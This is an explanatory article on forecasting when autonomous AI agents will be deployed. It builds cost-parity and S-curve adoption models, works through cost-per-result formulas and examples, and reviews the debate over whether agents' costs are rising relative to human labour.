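# Forecasting when autonomous AI agents will be deployed, using cost-parity diffusion models

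## What a cost-parity forecast claims and what it is made of

A cost-parity diffusion model forecasts when AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, will take over work that people do now. The forecaster first estimates when an agent will become cheaper than a person for a given piece of work, then assumes that employers will adopt it along an S-shaped curve, with a few adopting at first, many following within a short period, and the rest adopting later. This produces a date or range of dates for actual use, and sometimes an estimate of the jobs lost. Economists developed the second step to study seed corn and factory machinery long before anyone applied it to AI.

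A cost-parity forecast predicts when AI agents will be deployed, which most AI forecasts do not. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found that most methods predict when a capability will first appear, and that fewer predict its use or its effects on society.

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a job that takes a professional two hours, though the agent may finish in minutes. METR's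 latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models handle tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

An employer can't tell from a time horizon which work to hand over to an agent. One of the original paper's main authors explained in a note for METR (2026) that a horizon of so many hours does not mean people can delegate every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Success rates also vary a lot among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time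 on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Work inside companies looks harder still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates built on METR's benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The tasks behind the figures differ, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the direction agrees with METR's own warnings. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) also reports that models remain weaker at work that needs judgment.

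Even perfect tests would leave out price and the time organisations take to change. OpenAI's GDPval, a test built from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, comes closer to office work than most. On a subset of those tasks, expert judges rated a March 2026 model's answers as equal to or better than a professional's 83% of the time, according to Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that models matched the experts on GDPval while AI's economic effects stayed muted, and attributes this to the benchmark's failure to capture real work. That may well be right, but the effects would also be muted if agents were good enough and firms had not yet started using them, or found them too expensive once the cost of checking their output was included. A cost-parity model is an attempt to estimate when capable agents will become cheap enough to use and when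 firms will adopt them.

### Terms

An *AI agent* completes a task with little or no human direction. A system that opens a supplier's bill, looks up the order, writes to the supplier about a discrepancy and files the reply is an agent, whereas a chatbot that drafts an email to the supplier at a clerk's request is an assistant. RAND has modelled two hypothetical economies based on this distinction, a "Tool World" in which AI only assists people and an "Agent World" in which it can replace them completely.

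*Deployment* means regular use of an agent for real work. A hospital has deployed an agent if it sends every claim through the agent each morning, but not if it has only tried the agent on fifty old billing records. Counting such pilots as deployment would make the adoption date much earlier. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62% of enterprises were at least experimenting with agents and 23% were actively scaling them up.

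*Displacement* occurs when a role employs less human labour because agents do the work. In Tawil's example, a shop replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one overseer, and so employs three fewer people. If the shop kept all four cashiers and gave them other work at the till, it would have deployment without displacement.

A *consequential role* is one in which a single mistake can cause large or irreversible harm, such as driving, prescribing medicine or approving payments. Labelling photographs in a catalogue is not a consequential role, because a wrong label does little harm and can be corrected.

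*Cost parity* is the point at which an acceptable result costs the same from an agent as from a person, once all costs are counted. Suppose a translator charges $10 for a page. An agent produces the page for $1 of computation, and an editor then spends $9 worth of time making it usable. The total is $10, so the agent has only reached parity, even though the computation costs a tenth of the translator's fee. Ability does not guarantee parity either. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* considers transformative AI (TAI) that outperforms people at every kind of cognitive and physical labour, and notes that even such systems would have to be cheaper than people to spread, and might not be.

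An *S-curve* describes adoption that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. Of a hundred dental practices, three might buy an online booking system in its first two years, sixty in the next four and twelve over the following decade. The remaining twenty-five never buy it. The level at which the curve flattens, here 75%, is the *ceiling*.

### Three dates

Much of the quarrel over AI and jobs comes from people dating different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three:

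- the first time a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it;
- the point at which the capability is part of widely used products or workflows;
- the point at which it measurably affects productivity, labour markets or security on a large scale.

Computer scientists tend to forecast when AI will reach a given level of capability, while economists tend to forecast when it will affect jobs. So a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

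It is unclear how far apart the dates are. Sarma and colleagues note that when American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but a product can gain users quickly even if firms are slow to change how they work. The ChatGPT figure counts everyone who used the product, including people who were only curious, while the electrification figure measures an effect on output.

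A cost-parity model covers the period between AI agents becoming able to do a job and being deployed in it. The forecaster takes the capability date from another source, often a trend such as METR's, and estimates when the capable system will also be cheaper than human labor. The rest of the model describes how buyers respond.

### The five parts

Invoice processing is a good running example because it is routine and nearly every firm does it. When a supplier sends a bill, a clerk matches it against the purchase order and the delivery record, enters it in the accounts, queries anything that looks wrong and passes it on for payment. Most invoices take a clerk a few minutes, while the best agents can now complete METR tasks that take a person a work week. Clerks still process invoices, so task length alone doesn't determine whether agents replace them.

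The model begins with a *cost comparison* between a clerk and an AI agent. The clerk's cost is the time the work takes, priced at the clerk's full cost to the employer. The agent's cost includes computation, rerunning failed attempts, a colleague's review of doubtful cases, an allowance for bills paid twice, and a share of the cost of connecting the agent to the accounting software. (The next section gives the full formula.) *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) states the rule in its simplest form, that moving work from a person to an AI agent saves money only if the agent's risk-adjusted cost is lower, and that when the ranking reverses, the cheapest allocation of the work changes too.

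Under that rule, adoption is gradual because of the *spread of break-even points* among firms. If every firm had the same costs, they would all switch on the same day. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a bakery that might use computer vision, software that interprets images, to inspect ingredients. Checking food quality makes up about 6% of a baker's work, so a shop with five bakers earning $48,000 each could save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system costs. An industrial bakery spreads the same fixed cost over many more bakers. Brookings calls the size at which the savings equal the system's cost the "minimum viable scale". Likewise, a supermarket chain that handles a million invoices a year passes its break-even point long before a plumbing firm that handles thirty a month.

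The spread can also shift without any advance in AI. If a vendor builds one invoice agent and rents it to thousands of plumbers, no plumber has to pay the whole fixed cost. For this case, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the same rule as for a single buyer, which is to automate when expected total benefits exceed total costs, but sums the benefits and costs across all participating firms.

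The forecast also includes an *adoption lag*, the time between cost parity and deployment. The supermarket chain may have two years left on its software contract. Its auditors may want the agent to run alongside the clerks for a few quarters, and someone has to rewrite the procedures. These things delay deployment without changing the cost per invoice much. The lag is also the part of the forecast most open to abuse, because a forecaster who can lengthen it after the fact can explain away any failure of adoption. Forecasters should therefore state its length in advance and give a reason for it.

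The *ceiling* is the forecaster's estimate of how many invoices will ever go to the agent. Some never will, such as when a supplier disputes the quantity by telephone or a builder sends a photograph of a handwritten note. The firm may also insist that a named person approve any large payment, a consequential role within otherwise routine clerical work. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) defines a ceiling of this kind as the share of tasks on which the agent's long-run net benefit is positive, after subtracting the expected cost of failures and the time spent on oversight. This ceiling rises as agents improve, so a forecaster has to say which year's agents it refers to. It is also very hard to estimate from early adoption figures, for the same reason that METR declines to fit a levelling-off curve to its time horizons: when the data cover only the rising part of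 the curve, small differences in them produce wildly different end points.

The last step is the *conversion of adoption into displacement*. The share of jobs lost can differ from the share of work automated, and it is easy to confuse the two. Suppose an agent takes over 60% of the invoices in an office of ten clerks. These are the easy invoices, which took only 40% of the clerks' hours, so the remaining work still needs six clerks. Checking the agent's output needs one more clerk. The office therefore needs three fewer people, not the six that a careless reading of "60% automated" would suggest. If the firm is growing, or has the spare clerks chase late payments, it may cut nobody.

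Each part needs its own data, and each can fail while the others hold.

| Part | Data it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost comparison | Wages and time per task; price of computation; rates of failure and review; set-up costs | Buyers adopt in large numbers while agents still cost more, or refuse for years when agents cost less and nothing else stands in the way |
| Spread of break-even points | How wages, volumes of work and the cost of errors vary among users | Small, low-wage users adopt before large, high-wage ones |
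| Adoption lag | Dates of parity and of first regular use, for comparable technologies and buyers | Lags among similar buyers vary so much that no typical length exists |
| Ceiling | Share of tasks with a positive net benefit; legal and contractual limits | Adoption runs past the stated ceiling, or stalls far below it |
| Conversion into displacement | Hours per task before and after; growth in demand; where staff move | Adoption rises as forecast and employment in the role does not fall |

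Some of this data exists. For computer vision, the study behind the Brookings article used the US Department of Labor's O\*NET database, which lists the tasks in each occupation, to identify 414 tasks that a vision system could do in some way. It surveyed people who perform those tasks about how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of reaching that accuracy, and compared it with official wage statistics. That covers the cost comparison and much of the spread. Lags and conversion rates are harder to estimate because they have to come from the history of other technologies. Each part also needs to be checked separately, because a forecaster who puts parity three years too early and makes the lag three years too long will get the deployment date right by luck.

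### Where the method comes from

The diffusion half of the model began with studies of farms and factories. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches studied how American farmers took up hybrid corn, and asked how far profit explained why some regions started earlier and moved faster. Edwin Mansfield asked a similar question about industrial firms in 1961, and in 1962 Everett Rogers combined many such studies into a general account of how innovations spread. Frank Bass (1969) modelled first purchases, with buyers imitating one another, and John Fisher and Robert Pry (1971) treated the rise of a new technology as the replacement of an old one. Alpay and Alpay cite all five works as background to their model of agent adoption. The cost half has been applied to AI only recently. The vision study that Brookings summarises dates from 2024, and *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* now applies an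 S-curve to agents region by region, with later starts for places that have fewer AI employers. Forecasters who begin from the same comparison of machine cost and wage can still reach very different conclusions. Brookings expects a burst of automation where it is already cost-effective, followed by a gradual phase. RethinkX's *When will the disruption of labor occur* argues that AI and humanoid robots are approaching cost parity with human labour, and expects a disruption as fast as the car's replacement of the horse, which took fifteen years.

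## How to calculate when an agent is cheaper than a person

The *cost per accepted result* is a better guide than the price of a single run for judging whether an agent is cheaper than a person. It is the total cost of getting one output the buyer can use, including the cost of failed runs, of checking the output, and of mistakes the check misses, which can cost far more than the computation.

### The terms

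Suppose each attempt at a task uses computation worth *c* and has the same probability *p* of success. The buyer needs 1/*p* attempts on average to get one success, so the average computation cost per success is *c*/*p*. An agent that costs $5 an attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs $20 per success. Erol, El and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure for language models in *Cost-of-Pass* and compared it with the fee of a human expert, whom they assumed to be right nearly every time. If a model never solves a problem, its cost-of-pass is infinite.

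Checking whether an attempt succeeded costs almost nothing on a benchmark with an answer key, but in a company someone usually has to read the output. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier et al., 2026) therefore adds a review cost, *r*, which the firm pays on every attempt, including failures. A firm that retries until it gets an acceptable result then pays (*c* + *r*)/*p* on average.

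They also allowed for users who give up and do the work by hand, and applied the formula to questions about cars at BMW. They assumed that a person's answer costs $1 and each check costs $0.10. On questions about vehicle defects, one unadapted language model cost $1.43 per answer, so it would have been cheaper for staff to ignore it. Systems that first looked up company documents cost more to run but were cheapest overall because people had less to redo. The models were GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, which are well behind today's, so the $1.43 shows how a model can cost more than a person but is not a current price.

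The third term covers errors that the reviewer misses. If a share *e* of accepted results hides an error, and each such error costs *L*, the expected loss is *eL* per accepted result. The last term is the set-up cost *F*, for work such as connecting the agent to the firm's software and testing it, spread over *N* uses. Altogether:

cost per accepted result = (*c* + *r*)/*p* + *eL* + *F*/*N*

Cost parity is the point at which this cost equals the person's cost, which is hours worked times the full hourly cost to the employer, plus the expected loss from the person's hidden errors. That expected loss is easy to forget, and omitting it biases the comparison against the agent. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* includes risks for both people (mistakes, absence and staff turnover) and AI (reliability, compliance and reputation).

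### A worked example

Suppose a person takes four hours to do a task and is paid $60 an hour, so the task costs the employer $240. An agent's attempt costs $8 and succeeds 60% of the time. The same person spends half an hour reviewing each attempt, which costs $30, and 2% of accepted results contain a hidden error. The example leaves out set-up costs at first and assumes that the person makes no hidden errors.

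| Cost per accepted result | Each error costs $2,000 | Each error costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation ($8 ÷ 0.6) | $13 | $13 |
| Review ($30 ÷ 0.6) | $50 | $50 |
| Hidden errors (2% of results) | $40 | $400 |
| Total | $103 | $463 |
| Total with free computation | $90 | $450 |

If an error costs $2,000, the agent costs less than half as much as the person and saves about $137 per use. It would take 366 uses to recover a set-up cost of $50,000.

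If an error costs $20,000, the agent costs nearly twice as much as the person. Computation accounts for only $13 of the agent's $463 cost, so the agent would still cost $450 if computation were free. Costs in consequential roles are often split this way. The price of computation is the easiest part of the formula to extrapolate, but a forecast that moves the parity date earlier because computation is getting cheaper will be badly wrong for this kind of work.

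The hidden error rate matters much more. If each hidden error costs $20,000, the agent is cheaper than the person only if fewer than about 0.9% of its accepted results contain one. At $1 million an error, the limit is about one in 5,700. To be 95% confident that an agent meets that limit, a firm would have to check roughly 17,000 results and find no errors, which is itself expensive. But if the person and the agent both make hidden errors 2% of the time, at $20,000 each, the person costs $640 and the agent $463. So where errors are expensive, the parity date depends on the difference between two small error rates, and a firm may not know either rate well.

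A firm can also lower the error rate by reviewing more. Suppose that spending 90 minutes on each attempt, instead of 30, cuts hidden errors to 0.25%. The agent then costs about $213, slightly less than the person, even if each hidden error costs $20,000. However, reviewers spend two and a half hours on each accepted result, so the firm still needs more than half of the original labour, even before counting any review the law requires.

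### When retrying doesn't help

Dividing by the success rate assumes that a failed task has the same chance of success on the next attempt. Judging by METR's data, this is often false. GPT-5, for example, always failed a third of the tasks near its time horizon and always passed another third. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a reanalysis of METR's data in which repeated runs of a task by the same agent all ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

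Differences in success rates between tasks make the agent more expensive than the simple formula implies. Suppose the 60% success rate is an average over two equally common kinds of task, and the agent completes one kind 90% of the time and the other 30% of the time. It then needs an average of 2.2 attempts instead of 1.7, and if each error costs $2,000, the agent's cost rises from $103 to $124. Erol and colleagues avoid this underestimate by calculating the cost for each problem before averaging.

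In the extreme case, the agent fails at the same 40% of tasks every time, so a firm that kept retrying them would never finish. The firm should have the agent try each task once and give the failures to a person. That costs $38 for the attempt and review, $96 for a person to do the failed tasks and $24 for hidden errors, or $158 in total. The agent still saves money, but a person does 40% of the tasks from start to finish.

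### Why long tasks cost so much

The success rate also depends on the length of the task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple model in which the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured by the time a person would need. The success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer. If *T* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5 raised to the power *t*/*T*.

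Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. Ord suggests that long tasks are chains of subtasks, that failing any one subtask ruins the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Under this model, an agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than *T*. It reaches 80% success on tasks about a third as long as *T*, 90% at a seventh, 99% at a seventieth and 99.9% at about one seven-hundredth. An agent with a horizon of 40 hours, close to the work week that Faisal reports for recent models, would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes. Ord estimated that 99% reliability at any given task length would arrive about four years after 50% reliability, based on horizons doubling every seven months. With Faisal's doubling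 time of 3.6 months, the gap would be about 22 months.

A person's cost rises in proportion to the length of the task, but the agent's cost rises faster because each attempt takes longer and more attempts fail. The table extends the worked example to other lengths. It assumes that computation and review costs are proportional to length and that there are no hidden errors or set-up costs. The last column also assumes that the failure rate declines during the task.

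| Length for a person | Person's cost | Agent, constant failure rate | Agent, declining failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $15 | $2.45 (97% succeed) | $2.62 (91%) |
| 4 hours | $240 | $63 (60%) | $63 (60%) |
| 8 hours | $480 | $211 (36%) | $165 (46%) |
| 16 hours | $960 | $1,173 (13%) | $491 (31%) |
| 40 hours | $2,400 | $62,800 (0.6%) | $2,900 (13%) |

If the failure rate is constant, the agent is cheaper than a person only for tasks shorter than about 14 hours. This break-even length is *T* times the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the person's hourly cost to the agent's cost per attempt for the same hour of work. Free computation would raise it only from 14 hours to 16, because review would still cost money, while doubling *T* would raise it to 29. At the same prices, an agent with a horizon of 40 hours would break even at about 106 hours. That last figure assumes that the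 horizon measured on METR's tasks also applies to the job in question, which it often doesn't.

### Does the failure rate decline?

The version with a declining failure rate comes from Hamilton (2026), who refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machines survive. The curve adds a shape parameter to Ord's model. A value of 1 gives the constant failure rate, and lower values mean the failure rate falls as the agent works through a task. Hamilton estimated values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. The table uses 0.6. Larger models failed less overall, but their shape parameter did not improve with size in the limited data available.

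In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and wrote that agents do better on long tasks, and worse on short ones, than his half-life model implied. Length therefore still adds a cost penalty, but a smaller one. In the worked example, break-even moves from 14 hours to about 34.

Agents' performance at high reliability is less clear. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit about equally well, since they nearly coincide around the middle of the success range. They diverge at the ends. According to Ord, the task length at which agents are 99% reliable is twenty times shorter on the Weibull curve than on the logistic one, and he calls such estimates "deeply uncertain". This uncertainty matters little for drafting reports, which someone can redo, but it makes any parity date for a consequential role very uncertain.

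Zhao has since shown that a curve of success against task length can't establish that the failure rate declines within a task. Suppose an agent's chance of failing per minute is constant within each task but higher on harder tasks. As tasks get longer, the agent fails nearly all the hard ones, so most of its remaining successes come from the easy ones. The overall curve flattens as Hamilton observed, even though the agent never becomes more reliable as it works. Zhao also examined repeated runs of the same task, which provide information that the curve doesn't, and found no evidence of a decline there either. This doesn't prove that the rate is constant or rising, because the analysis assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one.

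That assumption failed in Zhao's own experiments, in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, worked through chains of simple arithmetic. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573 of 800. When the model received the second half as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to that of a short task.

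The remedy makes economic sense, although arithmetic with a small model is very different from office work. In the worked example, a firm that can divide a 16-hour job into four 4-hour pieces, and check each one before starting the next, pays about $253. Attempting the whole job at once costs $491 or $1,173, depending on the failure model. The firm saves money only if a reviewer can tell that a piece is right before the job is finished, which is easier for software with tests than for a negotiating strategy.

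### What paid in computer vision

Set-up costs can make automation too expensive even where each use would be cheap. The most detailed evidence predates the current generation of agents. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the Brookings article, estimated what a computer-vision system as accurate as the workers would cost for each of 414 visual tasks, and compared that with what American firms paid people to do them.

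They assumed that a system lasts five years. Engineering cost $1.765 million up front and about $243,000 a year in maintenance, figures they took from an earlier project. They added the costs of training data and computation, which rose steeply with the accuracy required. They compared these costs with the pay and benefits of everyone in the firm who did the task, multiplied by the share of their work that the task made up.

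A vision system might do at least one task in 36% of jobs, but only 8% of jobs had a task that employers would save money by automating. Visual tasks accounted for 1.6% of US labour compensation, and firms could profitably automate 23% of that.

Varying the cost assumptions one at a time raised the share worth automating from 23% to at most 33%. Svanberg and colleagues also tried a "bare-bones" version with free data, free computation and a small engineering team, which cost $165,000 up front and about $123,000 a year. Even then, only 49% was worth automating, because so much of the work is scattered across small firms. For the bakery with five bakers, annual maintenance alone would cost more than eight times what the system saved.

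Brookings calls the cost of fitting a general system to a particular workplace the "last mile" problem. It estimates that even a firm with 5,000 employees would find less than a tenth of its visual work worth automating, but that the share would reach as much as 88% if vendors served whole industries at competitive prices. Sharing the set-up cost among firms therefore made far more difference than minimising it for each firm.

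The 23% figure is now out of date because it describes systems that engineers trained for one task each. Today's agents can already do many tasks and can write much of the connecting software themselves. There is also little evidence that the calculation predicted job losses. Combined with a measure of technical exposure, it explained 10.9% of the variation in unemployment risk across US occupations between 2010 and 2020, compared with 10.7% for the best earlier measure.

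### Splitting a task between person and agent

An agent that does all of the production still needs some human time for review. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) includes this time in the parity condition. For a task that takes a person one hour at wage *w*, the agent needs some computation plus *v* hours of human review and correction, so it is cheaper when the computation costs less than *w*(1 − *v*). If *v* reaches 1, the agent is never cheaper, whatever the price of computation, and higher wages don't change this because they make review more expensive too. The worked example with $20,000 errors is such a case if the expected loss is counted as correction.

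The same model gives the labour saved. If agents take over 60% of equally long tasks and each still needs a quarter of the original time, hours fall by 45%. (The price of computation in the model also rises with demand.)

Whether a person and an agent should share the production itself depends on how costs change within the task. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, a mixture of person and agent costs the weighted average of the two, so it is never cheaper than giving the whole task to the cheaper one. An organisation mixes them only when the two cost the same, when a rule requires some human involvement, or when it has several tasks with different costs. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* starts instead from the fact that each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. In the equation that Svanberg and colleagues used, halving the error rate takes roughly 300 times as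 much training data. A firm should then improve its system until the next gain would cost more than the labour it would save, and leave the rest of the task to people.

The worked example shows when splitting a task between a person and an agent saves money. Suppose one of the four hours is spent on a decision, such as whether to approve a claim, and that decision causes most of the hidden errors. The person still makes the decision, which costs $60. The agent does the other three hours' work for $40, including review and retries, with hidden errors in only 0.2% of results. Handing the case over costs another $20 of the person's time.

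| Cost of one hidden error | Person alone | Agent alone | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $240 | $103 | $124 |
| $20,000 | $240 | $463 | $160 |
| $100,000 | $240 | $2,063 | $320 |

Full replacement is cheapest when an error costs less than about $3,100, and the person alone is cheapest when an error costs more than $60,000. Between those points, splitting the task is cheapest, because the person can do the risky hour for less than the agent's expected errors would cost. If explaining each case to the person took two hours, though, splitting a task with $20,000 errors would cost more than having the person do all of it. When the handover costs $20, the split still takes a little under two hours of human time, so the firm saves about half of the labour.

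*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* estimates that firms acting alone could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for the kind of visual tasks Svanberg and colleagues studied, mostly by automating part of a task. The two models treat accuracy and labour savings differently, so the drop from 23% doesn't mean that automation became less attractive. The 2026 paper concludes that partial automation is often permanent rather than a stage on the way to full replacement. Its own results cast doubt on this for work that many firms do in the same way. When those firms share one system, each pays less for set-up, higher accuracy becomes worth paying for, and firms that adopt the system typically automate the large majority of the task.

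## What agents cost compared with people

When agents succeed at the self-contained software tasks in METR's tests, the computation costs roughly 3% of what a skilled person would cost. On the main test of freelance projects, however, the best agent in July 2026 produced acceptable results on about one project in six, so most attempts cost money without producing anything a client could use.

Toby Ord has argued that the cost of the best agents is rising faster than their ability. If he is right, each new capability costs more at first, relative to a person, than the last one did, and the delay between agents being able to do a task and doing it at human cost keeps growing. Deployment forecasts that extrapolate METR's time horizons would then be too early, and by more each year.

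### Ord's hourly rates

In December 2025, Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* what an agent costs per hour of work, measured by the time a person would need to do the same work. If time horizons and the cost of reaching them both triple in a year, the cost of agents relative to people stays the same. If the cost grows faster than time horizons, agents become less competitive even as they become more capable.

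METR's total spending on each model couldn't settle this, because METR wants to know the best a model can do and keeps spending until performance levels off, and with some models well past that point. Ord instead used a chart published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which plots each model's time horizon against the cost of the computation. The models' curves rise and then flatten, while the line for human engineers rises steadily because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task.

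Both axes are logarithmic, so any line with a slope of 1 marks a constant hourly cost, and lines further to the left are cheaper. For each model, Ord found the cheapest of these lines that touched the curve, and called the point of contact the *sweet spot*. Just before that point, a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by more than 10%, and just after it by less. He also marked a *saturation point*, where the curve's slope has dropped to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord admits that one tenth is arbitrary, but the saturation point is closer to the performance METR reports in its headline figures.

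The engineer costs $120 an hour at best. At the task lengths where they are cheapest per hour, the agents range from $0.40 an hour for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Longer tasks cost much more per hour. Grok 4 costs $13 an hour at the point where its curve flattens. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 costs $350 an hour and fails half the time.

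Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He concluded that unsustainable spending accounts for part of METR's trend, and that practical use of agents will fall increasingly far behind it.

He acknowledged that the chart covers few models and that the correlation at the sweet spot is weak. METR had also based its prices for the OpenAI models, which came out as the most expensive, on an older model called o1, so their true costs could be several times lower. In a similar METR chart that counts tokens, the fragments of text vendors charge for, the gap between OpenAI's models and the rest is smaller.

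### What successful runs cost

A 2026 reply to Ord used METR's records of individual runs to divide the cost of each run's tokens, at the model's price, by what a person would have cost for the same task. For each model, it then took the median of this ratio across solved tasks whose length was between 0.79 and 1.29 times the model's time horizon. The median was roughly 3% for current models and had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Among solved tasks, longer ones also didn't cost more relative to a person than shorter ones.

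The author also asked how fast horizons would have grown if employers had refused to pay more than a fixed fraction of human cost. An agent's affordable horizon is the longest task it solves within that limit at least half the time. With limits between a quarter and 1/32 of human cost, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, about the same as with no limit. The 1/32 limit excludes some models altogether, but enough recent models meet it for the trend to continue.

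Both analyses use METR data, but their results differ greatly. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, yet Ord's method gives it a horizon in that range only with a budget of more than $10 per task. The reply attributes the difference to how METR calculates horizons. METR fits one curve to tasks of every length, so successes on very long tasks raise the length at which the curve crosses 50% success. To reach its full horizon, a model therefore needs a budget that covers tasks well beyond that horizon. Most of the growth in GPT-5's horizon above a $10 budget came from tasks that take people four to sixteen hours. Ord calculates an hourly cost by dividing this large budget by the much shorter horizon.

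Suppose an agent always costs $2 per hour of human work, so an eight-hour task costs $16. Suppose also that its measured horizon reaches two hours only when the budget is large enough to include its successes on eight-hour tasks. Ord's method would divide $16 by two hours and give $8 an hour, four times the true rate. According to the reply, the overstatement for the models in METR's data is between 9 and 64 times the median cost. An error that varies so much between models could easily create or hide a trend.

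The reply is right about this. The budget is the most an agent may spend on a task, and most runs spend far less. An employer deciding whether to hand over two-hour tasks needs to know what those tasks cost. Ord's figures aren't hourly wages, but they do indicate how large a budget an employer must authorise to get everything a model can do.

The 3% figure has weaknesses of its own. It covers only successful runs, and at any given length agents probably succeed on the cheaper tasks. Including failures raised the ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are also expensive, but changed it little for most other models. The costs are also estimates, because vendors charge more for output tokens than for input tokens and METR's files give only the total. The author assumed a roughly even split. The prices came from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost twice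 what Anthropic charged directly. METR also ran different models with different supporting software, which makes their costs harder to compare.

The human cost also needs adjusting, because METR times contractors who are new to the project and warns that this probably overstates how long an expert would take in a real job. If a company's own engineer needs a third of the time, the cost ratio is 9%. If the agent also succeeds only half the time, and failed runs cost as much as successful ones, the ratio rises to 18%. So even under fairly harsh assumptions, agents are well past cost parity on this kind of task when only computation is counted.

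None of this covers the cost of review and correction. METR points out that if a better agent needs help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. As of May 2026, METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the cost ratio for week-long tasks is largely unknown.

Ord commented on a draft of the reply. In the discussion of his own essay, he accepted that a subset of METR's data was enough to raise the question but not to answer it. Epoch AI accepts part of his argument in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* Much of the progress in recent models comes from reinforcement learning, which trains them by rewarding success and works largely by teaching them to use longer outputs well. Harder tasks therefore do cost more to run, and a vendor can't spread that cost over more users as it can with the cost of training.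 Epoch AI counters that the cost of any fixed level of capability falls fast.

### How fast a given ability gets cheaper

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell. It combines token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks. The number of tokens matters because a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, can be cheaper per token and still cost more per question. The estimate uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

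| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the price of a given score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

Software repair is the closest of the three to an agent's work, but it has the worst data. There are only 13 data points, and the interval includes the possibility that prices didn't fall at all. Prices also fell faster for better models, by 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

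List prices are a cruder measure. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median price of a million tokens at about $30 in early 2023 and under $0.50 in early 2026, a roughly fourfold fall each year. But that median mixes strong models with weak ones, and prices in the data range from one cent to $150.

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain that this can happen even as computation gets cheaper. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement in the score takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the last. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles.

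A different set of data supports Ord's worry for some abilities. On the science questions, record scores improved 48% faster than scores adjusted for cost. The difference was only 12% for software repairs and 14% for competition mathematics. METR's tasks are mostly software, so these results fit the reply to Ord better than they fit his worry.

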